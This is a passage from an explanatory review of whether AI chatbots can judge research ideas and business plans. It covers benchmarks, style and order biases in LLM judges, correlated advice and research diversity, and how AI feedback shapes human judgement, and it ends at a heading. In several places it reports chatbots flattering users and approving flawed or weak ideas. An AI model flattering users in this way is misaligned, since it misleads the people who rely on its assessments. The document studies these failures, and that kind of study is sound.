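*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures taste by scoring papers from six disciplines on an index. Citations count for 29.5% of the index and journal prestige for 15.3%. The number of authors and countries involved counts for another 10.1%, so a paper by one person scores lower than the same paper by an international team. The researchers chose the weights by checking which features of 998 quantum-physics papers predicted citations and journal prestige, then applied the same weights to medicine and finance. A model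 that closely matches this index has learned what successful papers look like, but it may not know which projects are worth starting.

Citations may become less informative as AI writes more of the literature. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers on one topic, with the authors and other signs of status hidden, and let them cite only a few. Models from different companies preferred the same papers, but domain experts choosing from the same lists showed no such agreement. If many authors let models choose their references, a judge trained on citation counts will partly learn which papers other models prefer.

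### How the wording changes the verdict

A good judge should rate an idea the same however its author describes it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took ideas from 600 papers and made 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, by making the description grander, longer or more confident. Others changed the substance, by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

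The four general-purpose models tested were poor at judging substance. They gave the version with better substance a higher score only 50.4% of the time. When a solid idea in plain words competed with a hollow or flawed one in persuasive words, the solid idea scored higher 55.4% of the time. A tie counted as a failure, and some models may have given both versions the same score, so these figures don't mean that the models were scoring at random. Results also varied widely between models. With no background reading, Llama-3.1-8B gave the better version a higher score in 2% of comparisons, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 76% and the small Qwen3.5-4B in 86%. None of them was among the strongest models of 2026.

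Style had a smaller effect on which ideas ranked highest than the paper's title suggests. Restyling changed 4.6% of the places in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30, or about five ideas out of 30. An idea near the cut-off could still gain or lose a place through wording alone. Restyling affected clarity scores most, and these ought to depend partly on the writing. Telling the models to allow for style hardly helped, but a separate program trained to identify the style for them raised their success at recognising substance to 75.9%.

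Whose idea it is can also affect a model's feedback, as Sharma and colleagues found with poems and arguments. Nobody seems to have measured this for research proposals or business plans, so it isn't clear how much the engineer would gain by presenting the microphone as a colleague's idea.

### One idea at a time or a ranked list

Ranking ideas can reveal a model's preferences even when it approves of nearly all of them. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that models without special training mostly gave positive, very general feedback and seldom criticised. They then compared two ways of using models to predict which of 1,000 papers a conference had accepted. The true acceptance rate was just under 32%.

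The researchers used an existing reviewing program to have the models accept or reject each paper. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85.4% of them, QwQ-32B 69.2% and GPT-4.1-nano 17.1%. The researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini because it tended to reject everything. DeepSeek-R1's decisions were right 40.7% of the time, compared with 68% for rejecting every paper.

Ranking the papers was a much better way to find the stronger ones. The researchers ranked them using comments from DeepSeek-R1, the same model that had approved almost everything. The conference had accepted 50.2% of the papers in the top 30% of this ranking and 69.3% of those in the top 5%. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the improvement may not come from ranking alone. The reviewing program read whole papers, while the ranking method used summaries, compared each paper with related work and had a separate program turn the comments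 into a score.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, and its more confident predictions were much more reliable. Among the tenth of papers the model was most confident about, the conference had accepted 93.3% of those it ranked in the top 30%. That is only about 30 papers, and acceptance is again a judgment by reviewers, but the result suggests that it is useful to know a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction.

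Telling a model what to look for made a smaller difference. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to focus on novelty or on significance raised the accepted share of its top 30% from 48.0% to 49.3%, while asking it to focus on soundness lowered the share to 47.3%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the soundness instruction lowered it by almost four percentage points. These drops fit the finding that models often approve flawed designs.

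Trehan and Chopra found that a model's choice between two ideas can also depend on their order. Before training, Qwen3-8B picked the winner in both orders on only 20.1% of Mule and colleagues' main test pairs and 3.6% of the pairs from other fields. Coin tosses would have averaged 25%, so the model was probably responding more to position than to content. Order affects larger models less, but it still affects them. The engineer can check for this by asking the model to compare the microphone and the records study twice, once in each order. If its choice changes, the model doesn't reliably favor either idea.

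### Business plans and repeated verdicts

Asking several times also helped with single ideas in a study of business plans. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models rank 60 business models written by AI and another 60 that people had entered in a competition. They varied the language model, the wording of the request and the role the model was told to play, then compared the rankings with those of human experts. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining them produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts'.

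Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) likewise found in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that a model's ratings of plans from a start-up competition correlated with those of experienced investors. Both studies used models that are now old.

The value of this agreement depends on how well the experts judge ideas. Judges in start-up competitions seem to have some skill, since their rankings in Howell's study predicted which companies later succeeded. The language-processing specialists in Wen and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would have done no better either. For the engineer, a model's agreement with investors is mildly reassuring about the microphone's chances as a business, but it is weak evidence about whether the device can pick up the sound of weevils.

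Combining verdicts cancels out mistakes that differ from one evaluation to the next. If five evaluations are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 68% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and their unanimous verdict looks far more convincing than it should. Asking one chatbot the same question five times removes only the random variation in its answers. Rewording the question and using models from different companies removes more of the mistakes, but if all the models overrate products that use AI, their average will overrate the microphone too.

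## Does shared advice reduce the variety of ideas a community explores?

Suppose ten engineers in ten countries each think of building a device that detects insects in stored grain by sound. The idea is odd but good, and everyone benefits if at least one of them builds it. Each engineer asks an adviser and follows its verdict, and every adviser has a 50% chance of rejecting the idea. If the engineers ask ten advisers that judge independently, the chance that all ten drop the idea is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all ask the same adviser and get the same verdict, the chance is 1 in 2.

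The shared adviser is exactly as accurate as the separate ones. Each engineer still has a 50% chance of a mistaken rejection, and on average five of the ten go ahead, so none of them could tell from her own experience whether her adviser was shared. But when the adviser is shared, all ten engineers are mistakenly rejected together. Mistakes that many people make together because they rely on the same adviser or similar ones are called correlated errors. A shared favourable verdict can also waste effort, since all ten engineers then build the same microphone when three or four attempts might have been enough.

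Chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes, because different models agree more often than chance would predict but not always. Even a little shared judgement can greatly raise the chance that everyone drops an idea. Suppose that one time in five all ten advisers give a common verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. Any two of them then agree only slightly more often, 60% of the time instead of 50%, but the chance that all ten engineers drop the idea rises from about 0.1% to about 10%. The exact figure depends on how the agreement arises. If nearly all the advisers reject some odd ideas and hardly any reject others, the same 60% agreement can give a figure nearer 4%.

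People who ignore advice make it much less likely that a community drops an idea entirely. If each engineer has a one in five chance of building the microphone whatever the adviser says, the chance that all ten drop it falls from 50% to about 5%, even with a single shared adviser. Bernardo and Welch give a similar reason for thinking that a group benefits from a few overconfident members.

### Praise for every idea and praise for a few

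Flattery could preserve variety. Suppose 100 people have ideas spread evenly over 20 subjects. If a chatbot praises every idea and everyone pursues their own, the community explores all 20 subjects. Some of the projects will be bad, but the praise won't have made people's ideas more alike.

Now suppose the chatbot's advice favours two of the subjects, and half of the 90 people outside them switch. The two favoured subjects go from a total of 10 people to 55. The other 18 still have 45 people between them, and on average fewer than one of those subjects loses everybody. A researcher who counted the subjects that still had people in them would find almost no change, while one who measured how crowded the popular subjects were would find a large increase. Studies of real research also differ in what they measure, which explains some of their disagreement.

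Uniform praise preserves only the variety people already have. If the 100 people had asked the chatbot for their ideas, or had all read the same article about AI start-ups, praising whatever they proposed would preserve very little variety. Uniform praise also doesn't help people choose between good and bad projects, so using it to keep a community exploring wastes effort on bad ones.

### Why some people should work on the second-best idea

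Variety can be valuable even when everyone knows which idea is best, because it can be a mistake for everyone to work on that idea. Kitcher (1990) explains why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, using the example of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray pictures of it or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure.

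Each extra person working on a method raises its chance of success by less than the one before. In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method can reach and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Suppose p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, k is 0.3, and there are 20 chemists. Each chemist who joins a method then closes about a quarter of the gap between its current chance and p. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so the chance that one of them works is the sum of their separate chances.

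| How the 20 chemists divide | X-rays | Model-building | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Best division for the community | 11 | 9 | 76% |
| Everyone seeks a prize for being first | 13 | 7 | 75% |

Kitcher's most surprising result, in the last row, is that selfish chemists do almost as well as a perfect planner could, and much better than chemists who each choose the method with the best prospects. The selfish chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, so a method becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded. Chemists leave X-rays until nobody can improve her own chance by switching, which happens with these numbers at a split of 13 and 7.

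If a chatbot told each of these chemists to use X-rays, it would be right about the method every time, but the community's chance of success would be 50% instead of 75%. Better judgement alone would not prevent this. An adviser would also need to consider how many people were already using each method. People seeking a prize do this themselves when they see a crowded field, but a chatbot that judges an idea on its merits alone gives them no reason to consider it.

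Unlike real researchers, Kitcher's chemists are equally talented and all know each method's chance of success. He also describes cases in which self-interest doesn't lead chemists to try a neglected method, because some methods make almost no progress until several people are working on them. A single chemist who leaves X-rays for such a method gains nothing, so she stays. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. This is one case where correlated advice would help, because a widely used chatbot could have a similar effect by encouraging many people to try a neglected method at the same time.

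Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that they had moved. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology even if the evidence at the time was against them. If du Toit had consulted a chatbot in 1930, an accurate one might well have advised him to stop, while a flattering one would have encouraged him to continue.

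### When people learn too quickly from a common source

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the management scholar James March (1991) gives another reason why unpromising ideas lose out. He distinguishes exploration, which means searching and experimenting, from exploitation, which means refining and using what already works. Exploitation pays off sooner and more reliably, and people get better at whatever they practise, so a group that learns from its results tends to explore less and less. It can become so good at an inferior method that a better one never looks worth learning.

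March also simulated an organisation with 50 members and a shared code, a body of official beliefs such as a company handbook. There are 30 facts about the world, each either true or false. The members start with random beliefs about them and the code starts with none. In each round, two things happen:

- Where the code differs from a member's belief, the member adopts the code's version with a fixed probability.
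- The code moves towards the majority view of those members who are right about more facts than it is.

In March's model, everyone eventually agrees with the code, whether or not it is correct. March found that the final beliefs were more accurate when members adopted the code slowly. If a member has a 0.9 probability of adopting the code's version of each differing belief in each round, and the code doesn't change, 1% of those beliefs remain after two rounds. If the probability is 0.1, 81% remain. The code is usually more accurate than the average member, so each person gains by adopting it quickly. But the code can improve only by copying people who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. Final beliefs were most accurate when the code changed quickly and members changed slowly.

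A chatbot resembles March's code in some ways. Developers train it on what people have written, people take its advice, and some of what they then write is used to train later models. If everyone adopted its opinion of which projects were worthwhile, later models would be trained on fewer records of people who tried something else. The comparison is loose because March's members never observe the world themselves, whereas the engineer can put a microphone in a grain bin and learn something no chatbot knew.

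### Zollman's model of shared results

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when people do test the world and share their results. Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe the simplest version of his model with an example about doctors. An old drug works half the time, and everyone knows this. A new drug actually works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors think its rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation runs as follows:

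1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors whose belief is above 50% prescribe the new drug, and the rest prescribe the old one.
3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
4. Each doctor revises her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with.
5. The doctors choose again, and the process repeats until they all prescribe the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

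If everyone prescribes the old drug, the mistake is permanent, because nobody is collecting evidence about the new one. This is the hot stove effect for a whole community. The community can easily make this mistake because the two drugs are so similar. Even with 1,000 patients, the better drug has about a 46% chance of producing fewer than 500 successes.

Suppose one doctor has an unlucky round with the new drug and records 485 successes. On its own, that result lowers a doctor's confidence in the new drug from 53% to 50%. If every doctor sees every result, this one can turn everyone whose confidence was between 50% and 53% against the new drug. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, only the unlucky doctor and those two neighbours see the result at first, and the others go on testing. Zollman found that the ring took longer to reach agreement but was more likely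 to agree on the better drug. He called the useful period of disagreement transient diversity.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other settings and found that the ring had an advantage only for difficult problems and small groups. With six doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring was only about two percentage points more likely than the fully connected group to find the better drug if that drug worked 51% of the time. At 53%, the advantage effectively disappeared. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the ring always reached the right answer and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

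Zollman's model is a poor argument for keeping researchers ignorant of each other's work. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community can reach the same accuracy with less delay by collecting more data, or by having people test options they don't currently favour. They do think transient diversity is valuable across different models. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many of the methods known to help groups solve problems work by prolonging this diversity.

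The best-known historical example is also weaker than it once seemed. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria now known to cause most stomach ulcers. In the usual account, which Zollman followed, Palmer's study persuaded everyone to abandon the correct theory, that bacteria cause ulcers, for about 30 years. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. Earlier studies had implicated the wrong microbes and other scientists couldn't reproduce the results, while treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt that there are many clear historical cases of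 too much communication leading a science astray.

The untried ideas that people take to chatbots are probably more like Zollman's difficult problems than his easy ones, because the options are hard to tell apart and good data are scarce. A shared chatbot may also connect people who never read each other's work. But the chatbot gives them an opinion, whereas Zollman's doctors shared results, and repeating an opinion to a thousand people adds no evidence.

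A flattering chatbot that makes everyone surer of their own idea could prevent a community from settling too early, since Zollman found that people who start with firm beliefs keep testing for longer. But the disagreement has to end at some point. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, a sycophantic chatbot makes people with opposite guesses each nearly certain of their own. People in that state may never change their minds, however much evidence arrives, so their community could keep a wide variety of ideas and learn little from it.

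An adviser could name several reasonable options to encourage exploration without flattering anyone. In the *Better than best* simulations, groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always switched to the best one available. If the engineer and nine colleagues all ask a chatbot for the single most promising project, they may all get the same answer. If each asks for five projects that would improve on their own current plan and picks one, they will probably pursue a wider variety of projects.

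### Has research become more or less varied?

These models show how shared advice could narrow a community's efforts, but they aren't evidence that it has. The closest evidence comes from very large collections of scientific papers, and two of the biggest studies seem to contradict each other.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical research. In 2025, 35.5% published in at least one field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. Had the earlier trend continued, the figure would have been about 29%. The average number of fields a scientist published in during the year rose from 2.3 to 2.8.

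A community's work can become concentrated on fewer subjects even when each member takes up a new one. If a chemist, a geologist and a doctor with one project each all add a second on machine learning, half of their combined projects are now on the same subject. Zheng and colleagues checked for this across the scientific community by measuring how unevenly papers were spread over more than 3,000 topics. They found that papers in the major fields became less concentrated after 2022. Scientists who left their main field also spread out more evenly over other fields.

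Hao, Xu and colleagues found less variety in research that uses AI (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They applied a language model to the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI methods. A second program placed each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers then drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI batches typically covered a range 4.63% narrower, and they were also narrower within more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

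Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured variety across 2.5 million full papers by how little two randomly chosen papers overlapped in vocabulary. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Bekkerman and colleagues |
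|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011–2025 | 1980–2025 | 2015–2025 |
| Sign of AI use | Wording typical of language models | AI methods in the title or abstract | None, only a comparison of years before and after 2022 |
| Measure of variety | Fields per scientist and spread of papers over topics | Range of subjects covered by a batch of papers | Difference in vocabulary between two random papers |
| Main result | More variety after 2022 | Less variety among AI papers | Little change attributable to language models |

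The first two results can both be true because they are about different uses of AI. A geologist who trains a neural network on earthquake records counts as an AI user for Hao and colleagues, even if she has never opened a chatbot. A biologist who asks a chatbot what to study next, does an ordinary laboratory experiment, and has the chatbot polish the text would probably count for Zheng and colleagues but not for Hao and colleagues. Most of the AI methods Hao and colleagues found were older ones for recognising patterns in data, and chatbots existed for only a small part of the period they studied.

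Zheng and colleagues compared the same group of scientists before and after 2022, whereas Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Papers that share a method may well have more in common than papers chosen at random, so papers that use any popular laboratory technique might also cover a narrower range. Fewer than one in a hundred papers used AI, so their narrower range doesn't mean that science as a whole has become 4.63% narrower. Science would become narrower if scientists left neglected subjects to use AI on popular ones.

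Hao and colleagues examined why AI research is clustered and found that the availability of data mattered most. A topic's popularity, the impact of its papers and its priority among funders were almost unrelated to AI use. This suggests that scientists used AI on subjects with plenty of data. It gives little support to the idea that an AI's assessment of their projects led them to those subjects.

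If data are the main cause, AI that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect. A good example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, including many whose shape nobody had worked out by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown shapes then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known. They have found no such shift in early drug development so far.

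Zheng and colleagues' evidence about chatbots is also indirect. Scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing entered more new fields than others, but they had also done so before 2023. The gap widened afterwards, so language models may have strengthened a habit these scientists already had. Other changes, such as remote collaboration after the pandemic and new funding, could also have contributed. The study included only scientists with at least three papers in the collection from 2023 to 2025, which favours people who were busy in the years when exploration rose. The increase remained when the researchers accounted for the number of papers each person published, so this selection rule probably doesn't explain all of it.

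Text-based measures can also mislead. Bekkerman and colleagues first found a steep fall in variety in health and life sciences after 2022, just when language models arrived. Most of the fall came from standard passages about licensing, data and authors' contributions, which journals had begun to include in more papers. After they removed 105 such terms, the trend looked much more like the steady trends in physics and mathematics.

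Chatbots may also broaden what scientists read. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the research papers that Bing users opened before and after the search engine added an AI chat feature in February 2023. It also compared authors' citations before and after they began using language models. Both comparisons suggested that AI led people to a wider range of earlier work. This is evidence against the fear that AI search would send everyone to the same famous papers, though people who read more widely don't always choose more unusual projects.

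None of these studies can isolate the effect of a model's encouragement. Scientists may have entered new fields because a chatbot praised the idea, explained unfamiliar terms, or wrote code they couldn't write themselves. The studies also cover only published papers, so an idea that many people dropped after the same lukewarm reply would not appear in them.

### An experiment on AI suggestions

Experiments can test cause and effect, but the best-known one on variety tested AI-supplied story ideas rather than shared advice. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Other people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Access to AI ideas improved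 the ratings, especially for the less creative writers, so each writer had good reason to accept the help. But stories written with that access resembled each other more than stories by people working alone.

In this experiment, GPT-4 suggested ideas but did not evaluate any. The writers who used it got their starting points from the same source, whereas someone who asks for an opinion already has an idea. Much of the sameness may come from letting a model choose the subject, as it seemed to in Zhong and colleagues' research proposals. Praising a story that a writer had already planned might not change the variety of stories, or might even increase it by giving people the confidence to write something strange.

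An experiment on evaluation would need to randomise whole groups. Researchers could form several hundred groups of ten, let everyone propose projects, and give each group either one model for all ten members or ten different models of similar accuracy. They would then count how many different projects each group pursued and how often nobody pursued a good one. A trial that compared only individuals could miss the problem, because the average person does equally well in both kinds of group when the models are equally accurate.

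## Does AI feedback change people's own judgement of ideas?

An engineer who shows a chatbot fifty ideas in a year may become better at judging ideas, because she gets more feedback than any colleague would give her, or worse, because she lets the chatbot do the judging. No known study has followed people for long enough to find out. The available evidence comes from researchers' accounts of how they learned, experiments on much quicker judgements, and tests of people who have just lost access to an AI.

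### How researchers acquire taste

Research taste is hard to learn because results come slowly. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the AI researcher Chris Olah explains that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers find out only a few times a year whether their taste was right. Most of his exercises replace the real result with feedback that is easier to get. In one, a researcher lists some ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ratings they disagree on. In another, researchers watch other people try ideas that the researchers also had, and compare the results with what they expected. Someone who brainstorms often may have a hundred ideas for each one they try, so other people's attempts can teach them a lot.

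These exercises work best when people make a prediction first. If the engineer hears that a rival's grain sensor failed, she can easily persuade herself that she saw it coming, unless she had written down a 70% chance of success. Guessing a mentor's answer before hearing it helps in the same way, because any surprise shows her where their reasoning differs.

Olah quotes another AI researcher, Christian Szegedy, who blamed most of his research errors on listening to respected mentors' criticism, and said that most of his best work began with ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

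### What a chatbot can add or replace

A chatbot can rate hundreds of ideas in an afternoon and explain every rating, while a mentor might rate ten. But if the chatbot rated every machine-learning project a point too high, the engineer would learn from those ratings to do the same.

Chatbots that flatter users are also poor mentors. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that users can get around this by telling the model that a friend wrote the piece and loves brutally honest feedback. Criticism then becomes the response that pleases the user. Nanda finds this very effective, and once received comments on a blog post under the heading "Air of Arrogance". But harsh feedback helps people learn to judge ideas only if it is harsher on worse ideas, and some models reject good and bad proposals alike when told to be strict.

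Relying on a chatbot can also lead people to skip the steps that teach them to judge ideas. If the engineer reads its verdict before forming her own view, she has no prediction of her own to compare with the result. She may never check the result at all if she already counts the idea as good because the chatbot praised it.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models this loss of practice mathematically for people who use an AI to judge whether evidence supports a claim. In the model, people learn mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and a genuine check counts as full practice even if they reach the wrong answer. They learn very little from copying the AI's verdict, even when it is correct. People check less when the AI seems more reliable, so they could learn less from using an AI that is always right than from using one they know makes mistakes.

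In the model, a user's trust also changes as she sees the chatbot's verdicts tested. Her trust is (κ × ρ + m) ÷ (κ + n), where ρ is the accuracy she has been told to expect, κ is the weight she gives that claim, measured in tested verdicts, n is the number of verdicts she has seen tested, and m is the number of those that proved right. Suppose she is told that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and gives that claim the weight of ten verdicts. If 12 of the 20 verdicts she then sees tested prove right, her trust falls to (9 + 12) ÷ 30, or 70%. If she never tests any of her ideas, n stays at zero and her trust stays at 90%, however bad the chatbot's judgement is.

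Trattner has simulated the model but not yet tested it on people. The model also assumes that a correct explanation follows every judgement, which nobody can provide for a microphone that doesn't exist yet.

### Learning an AI's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people adopt an AI's bias in their own judgements. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and answered "sad" 65% of the time.

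Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces with the network's help. For each group, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. Before using the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While using it, they initially answered "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no detectable change. Those answers were only 55% "sad", so there was less bias to learn. But people's beliefs about the source also mattered. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, participants answered "sad" only 55.3% of the time in the last block.

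In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people absorbed part of an algorithm's bias. The researchers asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right, and showed them an algorithm's answer after each estimate. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and people's own estimates rose by about 2 points over 30 trials. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, people's bias averaged about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, so an AI with good judgement might improve its users' judgement by example. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equal.

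The researchers found a similar effect with a social judgement. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

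As in these tasks, people judging ideas have only a vague impression to go on, and they see the AI's answer long before they learn the truth, if they ever do. But the participants who judged faces made hundreds of nearly identical judgements in quick succession, for a performance bonus of at most £2. The engineer's ideas differ from one another, and the chatbot gives reasons that she can dispute. Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the learned bias lasted.

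If it did last and the figures carried over, even a small bias could change her decisions. Suppose the chatbot overstates the chances of AI devices by 15 percentage points and she absorbs a fifth of that. Even if she never asked the chatbot about the microphone, her own estimate of its chances would rise from 6% to 9%, above her break-even point of 8%.

### Judgement after the AI is gone

A direct test would show people an AI's verdicts while they judge ideas for several weeks, then take the AI away and compare their judgement with that of people who never had it. None of the studies that Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) review in *When AI performs, what remains?* is a test of this kind.

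The closest experiments to this question are about fake news. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real. Discussing the items with an AI raised their accuracy from about 60% to 90%, but on new items without the AI, it was about 60% again. They had learned the answers for the items they discussed, but their own skill had not measurably changed.

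*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four news items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any AI help, is a better guide to lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. The study also had no group without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain either fall. The results give no sign that a month of AI feedback improved people's own judgement of news, and only weak evidence that it made their judgement worse.

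Researchers have run more of these tests on learning and problem-solving. In the table, the result for fractions comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), and the one for finding the cause of a problem from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). Riva and colleagues describe the others.

| Task | Participants | How people did alone after using AI |
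|---|---|---|
| Solving fraction problems | 585 adults | Solved fewer than people who never had AI |
| School mathematics | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Exam grades 17% lower after unrestricted use, with most of the loss avoided if the AI gave hints |
| Learning a programming library | 52 developers | Scored 50% on a quiz, against 67% for people without AI |
| Learning an unfamiliar topic | Undergraduates | Scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, with gains lasting at least a week |
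| Patent work | 133 lawyers | Gains mainly among senior lawyers, with none on average for juniors |
| Finding the cause of a problem | Adults with more or less education | No sign of harm, and a modest gain for the less educated |

People tended to do worse afterwards when the AI had given them answers, and better when it had given hints or explanations. For instance, the undergraduates who had asked for explanations had larger gains a week later than those who had the AI write for them, though the students chose how to use it. When a chatbot evaluates an idea, its score is more like an answer and its reasons are more like an explanation.

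The patent study may be the most relevant to taste because its later task, marking up a document, required judging what was wrong with it. Junior lawyers gained more than senior ones while they had the AI, but on average they kept no advantage without it. If judging ideas works the same way, AI feedback would improve taste most in people who already have some.

Success with an AI's help can give people the wrong idea of their own ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did later without it. *VizCrit* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 36 novice designers who revised a flawed design. Those whose software pointed out problems and suggested fixes left fewer flaws, and rated their own work as more creative, than those who received textbook principles. But independent experts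 saw no significant difference in creativity, and tests showed no significant difference in learning. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### How consistent people's judgement is

To find out whether AI improves or weakens people's judgement, researchers need to know how much that judgement varies without AI. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. The participants were 21 faculty members and 42 postdoctoral fellows, students and research staff from six departments. Each time, six of the ideas were AI-written. The seventh came from a published paper close to the participant's field and was the same both times, though participants didn't know it would be repeated.

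The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Despite the paper's title, this rise is not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that researchers as a group became more generous. The evidence is stronger that individuals were inconsistent. The reliability of their ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two occasions. A change in one person's rating would have to be about 4.4 points to clearly exceed their usual inconsistency. The researchers did not detectably change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

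The reliability might have been higher if the ideas had varied more in quality. All the repeated ideas came from papers that other researchers had cited, and people judge more consistently when some ideas are excellent and others terrible. The study also can't show whether AI changed anyone's judgement, because everyone read AI-written ideas.

Inconsistent ratings limit how closely any model's judgements can match researchers' ratings. If a model perfectly predicted each researcher's long-run average opinion, its correlation with a single rating would be only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. Averaging two ratings from each researcher would raise that limit to about 0.86. A model that correlates at 0.6 with an expert's single rating may therefore predict the expert's average opinion better than that figure suggests. But *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reported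 correlations below 0.35, which inconsistency on this scale can't fully explain.

Tuning a model to one set of human ratings is also risky. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI judge to match the first ratings and had it select ideas for the second occasion. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier selection, but the idea rated on both occasions had risen by more, so the researchers concluded that the gain disappeared. After correction for this rise, the change was −0.16 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible.

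Replacing human judges with models creates a different problem, because models may rate ideas chosen with AI more highly than people do. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), people and language models both scored the creativity of proposals from teams, some of which used AI only to select among their ideas. Human judges scored those teams 0.20 standard deviations above teams without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The models scored them 0.78 above. If the engineer chose ideas with one chatbot and had another grade her choices, she could easily conclude that her taste had improved, even if human judges would see little or no improvement.

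### Writing the forecast first

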